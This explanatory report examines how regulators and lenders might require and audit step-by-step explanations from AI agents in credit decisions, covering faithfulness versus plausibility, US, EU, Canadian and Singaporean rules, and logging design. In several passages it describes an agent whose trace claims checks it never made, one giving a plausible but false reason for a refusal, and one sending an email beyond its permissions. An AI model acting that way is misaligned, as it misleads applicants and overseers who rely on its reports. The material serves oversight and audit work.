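# Requiring and measuring step-by-step explanations of AI decisions in financial services

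## What a step-by-step explanation of a financial decision is

A step-by-step explanation of a financial decision describes both the outcome, such as a refused loan, and each stage of the work by which a bank, insurer or investment firm reached it. Some laws already require lenders to give customers reasons for a refusal. The demand for an account of every stage is newer and follows a change in the software. Lenders typically ran an application through one statistical model that returned one number. Some firms now give such work to an AI system that gathers documents, makes calculations, consults other models and acts on the results. TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* cites a 2026 survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which 52% of industry respondents were adopting such systems, with 29% running pilots and 23% further along.

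The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, published a consultation on these systems in June 2026. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, it recommends explanations that trace the intermediate steps and reasoning paths, not just the final output. The recommendation is not binding. Many of these systems already write out their reasoning as they work, but that reasoning may not reflect what drove the decision, so the recommendation may be harder to meet than it looks.

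### The parts of an agent

A language model is a program that continues text. It assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one of the more likely tokens at random, adds it to the text and repeats. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute (FSI) at the Bank for International Settlements, reports that this random choice can produce different outputs from the same input. It also reports that each output results from interactions among billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so nobody can simply trace where the output came from.

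An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps, calling tools and acting on what they return. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes agents as autonomous systems that can plan, reason and carry out complex goals. In most current agents, a language model chooses the next step. A language model can only produce text, so it acts through tool calls, writing the name of a tool and the values to send. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model continues. In *The Next Wave Arrives*, a market survey from the research group FinRegLab, Quick, Colter and colleagues (2025) include a calculator, a document search and an ordinary machine-learning model among the possible tools. They contrast agents with the models that lenders use to predict default, which generally do one narrow job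 and give the same output for the same inputs. They also warn that some people use "agent" for chat assistants that give advice but cannot act on it, so a requirement should define agents by their ability to act.

An agent's work produces two kinds of record, a reasoning trace and an action log. The reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought, is the text that the language model writes before its answer or action. The action log records what the agent received, called, changed and sent. The surrounding software keeps this log independently of anything the language model writes. The distinction matters because a trace can contain the words "I have verified the applicant's income" even when the log shows no call to any verification tool.

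The traces have a further weakness when several agents share a task. Ramasamy, an individual respondent to the FSB's consultation, argues that each trace covers only the agent that produced it, so no single trace explains why an agent received its inputs or what an earlier agent left out. Ramasamy also asks the FSB to distinguish a generated rationale from a verified explanation, a distinction that applies equally to a single agent.

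### An invented example: the refused car loan

The following case is invented, and so are its numbers. A lender uses an agent to handle applications for car loans. For one applicant the agent does six things:

1. It fetches the applicant's credit report.
2. It computes the debt ratio, which is monthly debt payments divided by monthly income.
3. It calls an income-verification tool, which confirms the income on the application.
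4. It calls a scoring model, a separate statistical model that returns a score.
5. It refuses the loan.
6. It writes the notice that tells the applicant why.

The lender fails any application that scores below 55, and this applicant scores 40. For comparison, the lender keeps a reference applicant, an ordinary case that passes with a score of 60. This applicant differs from the reference only in having a higher debt ratio and a smaller deposit. Swapping those two facts into the reference case one at a time, in either order, gives four scores.

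| Debt ratio | Deposit | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference applicant's | Reference applicant's | 60 | Pass |
| This applicant's | Reference applicant's | 45 | Refusal |
| Reference applicant's | This applicant's | 50 | Refusal |
| This applicant's | This applicant's | 40 | Refusal |

The notice names the debt ratio alone.

That is true, since the debt ratio lowers the score more than the deposit does, but either one alone would lead to a refusal. An applicant who reads the notice, pays off debts until the ratio matches the reference case and applies again will score 50 and be refused again, so the notice fails on what the field calls recourse validity. The two effects also don't simply add up, because the debt ratio alone lowers the score by 15 points and the deposit alone by 10, yet together they lower it by 20. How to divide those 20 points between the two facts is a matter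 of convention, and Shapley values, a method borrowed from game theory, are one such convention.

The scoring model produced the 40, but the language model also had to write the notice's sentence about debt. If the scoring tool returns only a number, the language model can't tell from it which fact lowered the score, so the reason in the notice has to come from somewhere else. The debt ratio is easy to cite because the agent computed it two steps earlier.

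### Three meanings of "explain each step"

A rule that each step must be explained can require three separate things, and a firm can provide one in full without providing the others.

A request for an explanation can be about what the agent did. The action log records which report the agent fetched, what ratio it computed, which tools it called and what they returned. For the car loan, the log could be complete and correct without giving any indication of why the score was 40.

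Someone asking for an explanation may want to know which facts influenced the result. A tester can find out by changing a fact, running the step again and checking whether the outcome changes. The table above shows this comparison for the scoring model, and a tester can produce it without access to the model's inner workings. The same method applies to the language model's choices. For example, a tester can check whether the agent would still have refused if the application had carried a different name, or if the credit report had listed the same debts in another order. The tester has to run each version many times to distinguish the effect of the change from that of the random draw.

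An explanation can also cover why the model weighed the facts as it did, such as why a small deposit lowers the score by 10 points when debts are low but only 5 when they are high. If the scoring model is a short decision tree, a person can find the rule by following the branches. Nobody can find it by inspecting a large language model. The model's reasoning trace has the form of reasons, but it is more output from the same model, so a lender has to test whether it describes the process that led to the refusal.

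The usual terms don't distinguish between these questions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find no agreed definition of explainability among financial authorities, so they define two terms. Explainability is the extent to which a person can be given an account of a model's output ("why did the model produce this output?"). Interpretability is the extent to which a person can understand the model's inner workings ("how did the AI model arrive at this output?"). By these definitions, an interpretable model is always explainable, but an explainable model may not be interpretable. A lender can explain an opaque model after the fact by describing its behaviour, for instance with a counterfactual, which states how the decision would differ if a specified fact were different. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also treat both properties as matters of degree, so a supervisor may well conclude "yes, to a certain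 extent".

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the two terms the other way round. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), explainability refers to how a system made a decision, and interpretability refers to why, including what the decision means to the user. A third term, transparency, refers to what happened. The FSI paper acknowledges the conflict in a footnote. The difference matters to a bank that has to work with both sets of definitions. If a contract promises "interpretability" in NIST's sense, the vendor must explain clearly what an output means, but a validator who reads the word in the FSI's sense will expect to see how the model works internally. NIST is revising its framework, so its wording may change. The FSI's definitions are the more natural default in finance because they were written with supervisors' rules on model risk in view, but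 a requirement is safer if it states the question that an explanation must answer.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Whichever question an explanation addresses, it can be accurate or merely convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate the two in terms that later research has largely kept. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing people find it. Take one sentence that the car-loan agent might write:

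> We refused the loan because your debts are too high for your income.

Suppose instead that the scoring tool timed out, and the agent treated the missing score as a refusal and then wrote this sentence. The applicant's debts really are high, so the sentence is true of the applicant and convinces readers. It is still unfaithful, because a software fault caused the refusal. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes this distinction in general terms, between a sound argument for the right answer and an accurate description of how the model got there.

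Suppose instead that the scoring tool worked, but the credit bureau had mixed a stranger's debts into the file. The sentence is faithful, because those debts did lower the score. The applicant, who owes almost nothing, finds it absurd and so discovers the error. A loan officer who sees only the file would find it convincing. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) treats plausibility as dependent on the reader's knowledge and biases.

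The notice in the original example falls between these cases. It names a fact that drove the score but omits another that would have been enough for a refusal. Jacovi and Goldberg argue against judging an explanation as simply faithful or unfaithful. Any explanation short enough to use leaves out part of the process behind a decision, so a critic can always find an input for which it is wrong. They ask researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which kinds of case. A lender then has a harder but answerable question, whether the notice is faithful enough for its use.

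They also think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst combination, and give the example of a judge who relies on a model's stated grounds for predicting that a defendant will reoffend. Language models may be prone to giving such explanations. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that their explanations of themselves are plausible by default, and suggests that training on human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, could make them less faithful. This argument about incentives doesn't by itself show how often a given agent's traces mislead.

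Firms commonly have compliance staff read a sample of step-by-step explanations and mark whether each makes sense. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that this measures only plausibility, because a reader who already knew how the model worked wouldn't need the explanation, and a reader who doesn't know can't tell whether it is right. This seems correct when a reviewer judges an explanation by its quality. The objection is weaker when the reviewer compares the explanation with the action log, because the log can show that a claimed step, such as verifying an income, didn't happen.

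Evidence that people work better with explanations doesn't show that the explanations are faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats usefulness to the reader as a separate property from faithfulness and plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg show why with a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words in a text whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights, reject the others and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model worked.

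### Who wants which explanation

Explainable AI always implies the question "explainable to whom?", according to *Explainable AI in Finance* (Wilson, 2025), a report for the CFA Institute, the investment profession's association. The report sets out the needs of six groups. Needs differ widely even among three of the people with an interest in the car loan.

The applicant wants to know about one decision. Wilson observes that people often seek an explanation when something violates their expectations, such as when a customer who has had similar loans before is refused. A breakdown of the scoring model would not help this person. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that a counterfactual may suit a layperson better, such as telling a customer that the lender would have approved their mortgage if their average debt had been 15% lower. For the car loan, a counterfactual must also address the deposit.

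The lender's model validator, who tests models independently of the team that built them, cares less about any single refusal and wants to know how the scoring model treats debt ratios and deposits across all applicants, whether that treatment makes economic sense, and whether the agent reaches the same result when it handles the same file twice. Testing each component separately won't answer these questions. Quick and colleagues caution that such testing may not give a full picture of how agents interact and respond to new information, and in the car-loan case the flaw arises when the language model turns the scoring model's number into a sentence.

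The supervisor examines the lender, so one incomplete notice matters mainly as a sign of what the other notices are like and of whether unlawful discrimination could go unnoticed. A supervisor also wants evidence that the agent stayed within its authority. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report from October, describes a call for firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. Neither the notice nor the reasoning trace can prove that the car-loan agent observed such a trigger. The supervisor would need the logged calls from steps 1 to 4, the score of 40 as the tool returned it, and a record of whether a person approved the refusal before the agent issued it.

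## What financial law already requires

In the United States, the refused car-loan applicant has a right to specific reasons for the refusal. In the European Union, the same applicant can ask how the lender used their data to reach the decision. Neither right requires the lender to explain every step. Supervisors can ask a lender for far more than customers can, but the main American guidance on testing and documenting models excludes AI agents. Lawmakers and regulators wrote most of these rules with human loan officers and statistical scores in mind, so applying them to an AI agent takes some interpretation.

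### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending and entitles a refused applicant to a statement of specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, sets out what the statement must contain. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) summarised both in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). It has since withdrawn the circular, but the law quoted there remains in force. Lenders must also give reasons when they close an account, worsen its terms or refuse to raise a credit limit. The statement must include the principal reasons for the decision. A lender can't simply report that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score or failed its internal standards, so a notice that said only "your score was 40 and our minimum is 55" would break the rule.

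The CFPB's official interpretation of the notice rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. In effect, the law requires the reasons to be faithful, even when they seem implausible. If the age of the car lowered the score, the notice must cite the car's age, even if the applicant can't see what that has to do with repaying a loan.

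Regulation B requires a lender to tell an applicant which facts influenced the result, but not how or why they counted against the applicant. For example, the lender can cite "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The regulation also gives the applicant no right to know why the model weighed the facts as it did or to see what steps the agent took.

The comments also forbid a lender to leave out any principal reason. The car-loan notice names only the debt ratio, although the deposit alone was enough for a refusal. The regulation doesn't prescribe a single method of choosing reasons, but the lender would still find it hard to argue that the deposit was not a principal one. It also can't say that adding the deposit would make the list too long, since the comments discourage only lists of more than four reasons.

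An agent could also go wrong by copying the factors behind an applicant's credit score into the notice as the reasons for refusal. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that used a credit score in a refusal to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent inquiries is one of them. Under the comments, disclosing these factors doesn't satisfy ECOA, because they explain the score and the lender may have refused the loan for another reason.

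Regulation B comes closest to individual steps when a lender combines a scoring system with what the rule calls a judgmental system, which is any other way of evaluating an applicant. The reasons must then come from the part of the process that the applicant failed:

- If the lender refused because of the score, the notice must cite scored factors.
- If the applicant passed the score but failed a later review, the notice must cite what the reviewer considered, even if the scoring model had used the same facts.
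- If the score fell in a grey band and the lender refused after a review, the notice must draw on both.

If another applicant scores 57 and passes, but the agent refuses the loan after reading the applicant's bank statements, the notice must cite whatever in the statements led to the refusal. The action log can show that the refusal followed a passing score and which statements the agent opened, but not which entries led the language model to refuse. To identify those entries, the lender has only the reasoning trace and whatever tests it runs itself, so whether the trace is faithful becomes a question of legal compliance.

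The comment on judgmental systems is also worded for a human decision-maker, because it ties the reasons to factors that "the person making the decision" actually reviewed. A lender would still have to describe the factors actually considered even if it argued that the comment can't apply when no person decides, because that general requirement doesn't mention a person.

The case is harder when the agent refused the loan because the scoring tool had timed out. A notice citing the applicant's debts would be inaccurate, because no part of the system had assessed them. The lender also could not call the application incomplete, because under the comments that reason applies only to missing information that the applicant can provide. No truthful reason seems to justify the refusal, so the sensible course is to process the application again. But the lender would first have to notice the fault,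 which the wording of the notice would not reveal.

### What changed when the CFPB withdrew its circulars

Circular 2022-03 concerned lenders whose algorithms are too complex for them to identify the reasons for a refusal. The bureau said these lenders must give the same notice as every other lender, may not use an algorithm that prevents them from doing so, and cannot use their failure to understand their own model as a defence. A footnote addressed lenders' methods for explaining an opaque model after the fact. Because these methods only approximate the model, the bureau expected lenders to be able to validate the approximation, and it warned that this might not be possible for less interpretable models.

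The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) concerned the sample refusal forms in Regulation B, which list common reasons for the lender to tick. The Independent Community Bankers of America, a trade association, summarised the guidance for its members in *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials by lenders using AI* (2023), saying that a lender can't use the sample forms and checklists if they don't reflect the actual reason for the refusal.

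The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. Almost a year later, RiskTemplate's *AI Explainability Documentation* (2026) told readers that Circular 2023-03 "still requires" specific and accurate reasons. Following this advice would do a bank little harm, because Regulation B requires such reasons anyway. But a policy or contract that cites the circular as authority relies on withdrawn guidance.

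Much of the 2022 circular quotes the regulation and its official comments, so withdrawing it changed less than it might seem to. Under one of those comments, ticking the closest reason on a form is not enough if it wasn't the factor actually used. A lender could still argue that it took reasonable care with a model nobody can fully understand, but neither the Act nor the regulation makes an exception for complex technology. Losing the circular's footnote about validation is more serious, because the official comments on notices require accurate reasons but don't require any test of the method that produced them. Such testing is especially necessary when an agent explains its own decisions.

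In 2026, the CFPB also amended Regulation B's provisions on neutral policies with unequal effects, statements that discourage people from applying, and credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. As of late August 2026, the comments on refusal notices still contained all the duties described above.

### American guidance for bank examiners

The second audience for an explanation is the bank examiner. On 17 April 2026 three federal regulators replaced the guidance on model risk that banks had followed since 2011. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as SR 26-2, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it with *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance describes sound ways to develop, validate, monitor and govern a model, including checks on whether the model's design makes sense and whether its predictions come true.

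The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no such theory behind them, as well as generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that both are new and changing rapidly. In the car loan example, the guidance covers the scoring model. It doesn't cover the debt ratio, which is simple arithmetic, the fixed rule that fails any score below 55, or the agent that connects them and writes the notice. A bank could follow the guidance in full without examining how the agent got from the score to the sentence about debt, which is where the example goes wrong.

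Even for the scoring model, the guidance is not enforceable. The OCC states that a bank won't face supervisory criticism for departing from it, and the regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. But KPMG's *Model Risk Management* notes that regulators can still criticize a bank when poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. An inaccurate refusal notice would be such a violation, whichever kind of software wrote it.

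Agents are still subject to supervision despite the exclusion. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* notes that, after excluding agents, the guidance says a bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for any system it doesn't cover. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relays a Reuters report from June that examiners had begun to raise AI in routine examinations. By August they were asking banks of every size how they govern the AI systems outside the guidance, according to CIMCON's *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents* (2026). Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes an OCC risk report from the spring that lists "lack of explainability" among the challenges of more advanced AI.

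In April the regulators promised a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. Such a request gathers views and creates no duties, but Goodwin took it as a sign that formal guidance would follow.

The OCC acted on its own in November. Its *Super Intelligence* (2026) announces a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of "super intelligence", the agency's current term for AI, following an executive order. The framework (OCC, 2026) lists credit decisions first among the activities it covers and is meant mainly for the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. It suggests that controls should depend more on the harm an agent could do and the authority the bank has given it than on how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate payments could be riskier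 than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes a framework under which a bank may document, before deploying an agent, what the agent is for, which data and systems it can use, what actions it can take and when a person must review its work. A bank may also consider explainability, among other factors, when it rates the risk of a use. According to the framework, AI does not change a bank's legal obligations but makes it harder to explain an outcome or detect a breach. One of the framework's sixteen components covers documentation and auditability.

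Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework and has created no enforceable standard. An examiner can use the framework to decide what to ask, but can't cite it as a rule that a bank has broken.

Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that the framework fails to address the fair-lending risk when an algorithm refuses credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). Applicants' rights under ECOA don't depend on the framework. The objection is stronger as a point about enforcement, because applicants can't tell whether a plausible notice is accurate. Someone with access to the lender's records has to check,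 and examiners are best placed to do it.

### The right to an explanation under EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to access information about how organisations use their personal data. Under Article 15(1)(h), this includes "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. For years it was unclear how much organisations had to disclose, until the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, addressed the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

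The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company pleaded trade secrecy. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and had sent her a score indicating very good credit, which contradicted the decision to refuse her.

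An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had broken the law, but the Vienna authorities declined to enforce the ruling, and CK went to court again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum information CK would need: the personal data that went into each factor, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert would also have given her a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

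The Court of Justice instead held that CK could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. It reasoned that the right exists so that people can contest a fully automated decision and put their own point of view, and they can't do either without understanding the reasons for the decision. A complex formula isn't enough because most people can't use it. The Court also ruled out "the detailed description of all the steps in automated decision-making", because that isn't concise or intelligible either.

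Under that passage, a lender that responds to the car-loan applicant by sending the agent's whole action log or reasoning trace has not met its duty under the GDPR. The judgment concerns only what the customer receives, so it doesn't prevent a supervisor from requiring a full record. A lender will probably need one anyway, because it needs some evidence of what the system did to show that its short explanation describes the procedure "actually applied".

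The Court suggested that it might be enough to give the customer a counterfactual, which explains how far different data would have led to a different result. For the car loan, this would be more useful than the American notice, because the lender would have to tell the applicant that approval required both lower debts and a larger deposit.

The Vienna court had worried that an organisation could give a false explanation if nobody could verify it. The Court of Justice only partly addressed this concern. It held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it reached the actual result, including why that result differed from the one it had sent to CK. It didn't give CK a general right to the data needed to test the explanation. An organisation that considers some of the information a trade secret, or that would have to reveal other people's data, must submit the information to the supervisory authority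 or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a law that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. A lender therefore can't refuse access just by citing a vendor's confidentiality clause.

Article 15(1)(h) guarantees this information only for decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. If an employee genuinely reviews the agent's recommendation and makes the decision, the lender may be able to argue that the article doesn't apply. That argument is weaker when a score largely determines the outcome. In a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

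### Consumer credit after November 2026

The European Union's revised Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), largely closes that gap for loans such as the one in the example. It has applied since 20 November 2026. Article 18(8) covers any assessment of creditworthiness that "involves" automated processing of personal data, so the lender must give an explanation even if a person made the final decision. Each country implements the directive through its own law, so a lender has to check each country's version.

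The consumer can request a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. It must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance, and its effects on the decision. The consumer can also give the lender their point of view and ask for a review of both the assessment and the decision. Because the explanation must cover effects on the decision, a lender that used an agent would have to explain what the automated part contributed to the outcome. A general description of how the system works would not be enough.

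Under Article 18(9), a lender that refuses credit must tell the consumer without delay and, where applicable, disclose that the assessment used automated processing and explain how to contest the decision. Unlike Regulation B, the provision doesn't require the lender to state its reasons in the notice. European applicants have to ask for an explanation but can then expect a fuller one, including some account of the assessment's logic. Regulation B entitles American applicants to the principal reasons but not to an explanation of how those reasons led to the decision.

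Article 18 also requires the lender to document its procedures for assessing creditworthiness, keep the information it used on income, expenses and other circumstances, and verify that information appropriately. For the car loan, this means keeping the credit report and the result of the income check. The lender may not take the information from social networks or use sensitive categories of data, such as health. An agent that searches the web for background on an applicant could break these rules in a single step. The written procedures wouldn't reveal this, because they describe what the agent should do, which may differ from what it did. Only a log of its tool calls would show it, and the directive doesn't explicitly require one.

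### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI as a product safety issue. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. Systems that assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance are also high-risk. Most investment uses fall outside these categories.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records are meant to make its operation traceable, so that the provider and the firm using it can identify risks and monitor how it works. Article 26 requires the firm to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and financial institutions keep them as part of the records they must already maintain under financial law. These provisions cover more of the process than anything in Regulation B or the GDPR, but they concern only events,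 so a log that records a tool call at 10:32 and a refusal at 10:33 could comply without containing a reason for either.

Article 86 gives a person who suffers a significant adverse decision based on the output of a high-risk system the right to ask the firm for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. If an agent gathers evidence, calls a scoring model and drafts the refusal, the firm would have to describe these roles but not justify each one. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so explanations of consumer loan decisions may fall mostly under the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive.

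The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. A firm should therefore take the date from the Act as amended, and should check Article 86 separately because it is outside the chapter the Commission proposed to delay.

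### Canada and Singapore

Canada's banking and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, has taken a different approach from its American counterparts. Its Guideline E-23 on model risk takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to federally regulated banks and insurers. Its definition of a model includes AI and machine-learning methods, with no exclusion for generative or agentic systems. A Canadian bank would therefore find it hard to leave an agent that processes applications out of its model inventory. The guideline covers how institutions identify, document, review and monitor their models, in proportion to the models' risk. It gives customers no right to an explanation, and its requirements apply to models rather than individual decisions, so a bank could document an agent thoroughly as one model without explaining any single decision step by step.

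In 2018, the Monetary Authority of Singapore published voluntary principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. Under these principles, customers who ask should receive a clear explanation of which data a firm used in an AI-driven decision and how the data affected it. This goes further than Regulation B, which doesn't require lenders to explain how the data affected the decision. In November 2025, the authority proposed broader guidelines on AI risk that would also cover AI agents.

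### Whether any of these texts requires an account of each step

None of these laws or guidelines requires a firm to explain every step of a decision to the customer or to a supervisor. The table shows how close each one comes.

| Text | Who receives the information | Required content | Reach into individual steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Applicant | Principal reasons, accurately described | Reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed |
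| SR 26-2 | Bank and examiner | Nothing enforceable | Covers the scoring model but excludes the agent |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Person affected | Procedure and principles actually applied | A description of all the steps is not an adequate answer |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Consumer, on request | Logic, risks, significance and effects on the decision | Lender must document procedures and keep the information used |
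| AI Act, Articles 12 and 26 | Provider, user firm and authorities | Automatic logs | Events, without reasons |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Person affected, on request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Role in the procedure as a whole |
| Guideline E-23 | Institution and supervisor | Documentation and review of models | The model as a unit |

The demand for intermediate reasons comes from the FSB's non-binding recommendation. Regulation B refers to stages, the AI Act refers to events, and the Court of Justice mentions steps only in holding that a customer shouldn't have to read through all of them. None of these texts defines a step, so a supervisor or bank that wants to make the recommendation an obligation has to specify what counts as one and what evidence the firm must keep about it.

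## Defining a step and recording what the agent did

An instruction to "explain each step" is too vague to test, because two examiners could read the same loan file and disagree about whether the lender had complied. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) lists what a statement about an agent must specify before anyone can check it: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the matter and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

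Zhao's example is a firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. On 6 March, the agent emails a document to a press address after a user confirms in the chat window. The firm's authorization server, which issues permissions, has none that covers this email. The firm's statement doesn't specify whether a click in a chat window counts as approval. Zhao's rewritten version covers only emails with attachments sent outside the firm in March. Each must fall within a permission that specifies the recipient and the attachment and that a signed-in person approved beforehand. The 6 March email contradicts this claim, provided the server's log is complete. To support the claim, an auditor would need evidence that the records captured every such email and that each one complied. If a necessary record has disappeared, the verdict may be "undecidable", and the auditor names what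 is missing.

### Five choices to write down

Requiring step-by-step explanations involves five such choices. The right-hand column gives one possible set for the refused car loan.

| Choice | Options | Possible answer for the car loan |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a step | A token, a tool call, a sub-decision or an action that affects the customer | Each tool call, and each choice that can lead to a refusal |
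| What the firm claims about it | What the agent did, what influenced it, or why | What the agent did, and which facts influenced the refusal |
| Who reads the explanation | Customer, validator or supervisor | The lender's validator |
| What evidence supports it | Reasoning trace, action log, another organisation's records, or tests with altered inputs | The log, checked against the credit bureau's records, plus tests with altered inputs |
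| How much error is acceptable | A limit on the share of steps, or of decisions, that fail | A limit per decision, fixed before testing starts |

The evidence has to suit the claim. If a lender must show what influenced a decision and may submit the reasoning trace as evidence, it can comply by filing whatever the language model wrote.

How much to include depends on the reader, but a lender can keep one detailed record and draw from it both a short explanation for the customer and a full account for the validator.

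The acceptable error rate depends heavily on whether it is measured per step or per decision. If 95% of step explanations are accurate and errors occur independently, a decision with 20 steps has a fully accurate explanation only about 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). A lender could therefore truthfully report 95% accuracy while most of its files contained an error.

### Fine steps and coarse steps

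The smallest step is a token, but explaining each one would be useless to almost any reader. A refusal notice alone may contain a hundred tokens, and there is little to report about most of them except the probability the model gave them.

Tool calls are more practical as steps, because the action log already records each one. But some important choices happen between calls. The car-loan agent called no tool when it treated a missing score as a refusal, so the log would show only a timeout and then a refusal. A definition that includes sub-decisions would cover this choice, but the drafter has to say which sub-decisions qualify. "Any choice that can lead to a refusal" is workable, because a developer can list the points where the process can end in one.

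The coarsest useful definition of a step is an action that affects the customer. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) separates calls that gather information from consequential actions, which change something outside the agent that matters to the task. In the car loan, the refusal and the notice are clearly consequential. Fetching the credit report might be too, because a lender's inquiry can lower the applicant's credit score.

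There is some evidence that explanations are more accurate when each covers a small unit of work. In *Keep Your Receipts* (2026), an agent built a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, and gave "receipts" stating what its work depended on. The study tested these receipts by deleting evidence. Receipts that covered a whole summary were wrong about two thirds of the time, almost always because they stated that the summary still stood without the deleted evidence. When the agent gave one receipt per sentence, the receipts were as accurate as those for single decisions to merge two entries. The study concludes that a receipt should have the same shape as the claim it backs. This seems likely to apply to refusal notices too, although the study didn't involve finance.

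The drawback of fine steps is that someone has to read them. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) points out that a log can show everything that happened without showing which events matter to a particular conclusion, and that working this out by hand takes longer as the session grows. Automated analysis is also difficult. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading agents, cites a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of the runs but the decisive step in only 14.2%.

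It is harder to say how many steps or rules a person can follow at once. The four-reason limit suggested for American refusal notices is only a drafting convention, and Kim and colleagues didn't run a trial with reviewers. A firm can measure the limit for its own staff by planting errors in records of different lengths and counting how many the reviewers catch.

LEDGER is meant to make long records readable. It copies the raw record of a session, groups related events into units of work, groups those into phases such as inspection or validation, and links each claim to the actions and files that support it. A reviewer can then work backwards from a conclusion. Kim and colleagues demonstrate this on two sessions, an analysis of air-quality data and an addition to a software library. In the software session, the resulting graph showed that the agent's first tests covered the main behaviour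 and that it added a check for missing inputs only later, although the finished code looked like a single piece of work. They report no accuracy scores. They keep the raw records visible because a language model does the grouping and linking, so the graph can be wrong.

For most lenders, the sensible compromise is to log every tool call, since storage is cheap, but require explanations only for choices that can change the customer's outcome.

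### What the record should contain

Ren and colleagues propose testing whether a reviewer can reconstruct a single decision from the records alone. They look for five elements: time-stamped inputs, the reasoning, a link from each order to the intention behind it, the model version and settings, and any human intervention. The most complete studies they reviewed record only three of the five. Reasoning text is among the most commonly recorded, probably because it is easy to save, while records of who approved an order are rare.

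The fields below draw on that survey and two other proposals. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) sets out what a firm must keep to rerun an agent, and *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026) describes receipts that show which model actually handled a request.

| Field | What to keep | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Documents and data as the agent received them, with source and time | Stale or altered data |
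| Model | The model requested, the model that answered, its version and settings | A vendor update, or a switch to a backup model |
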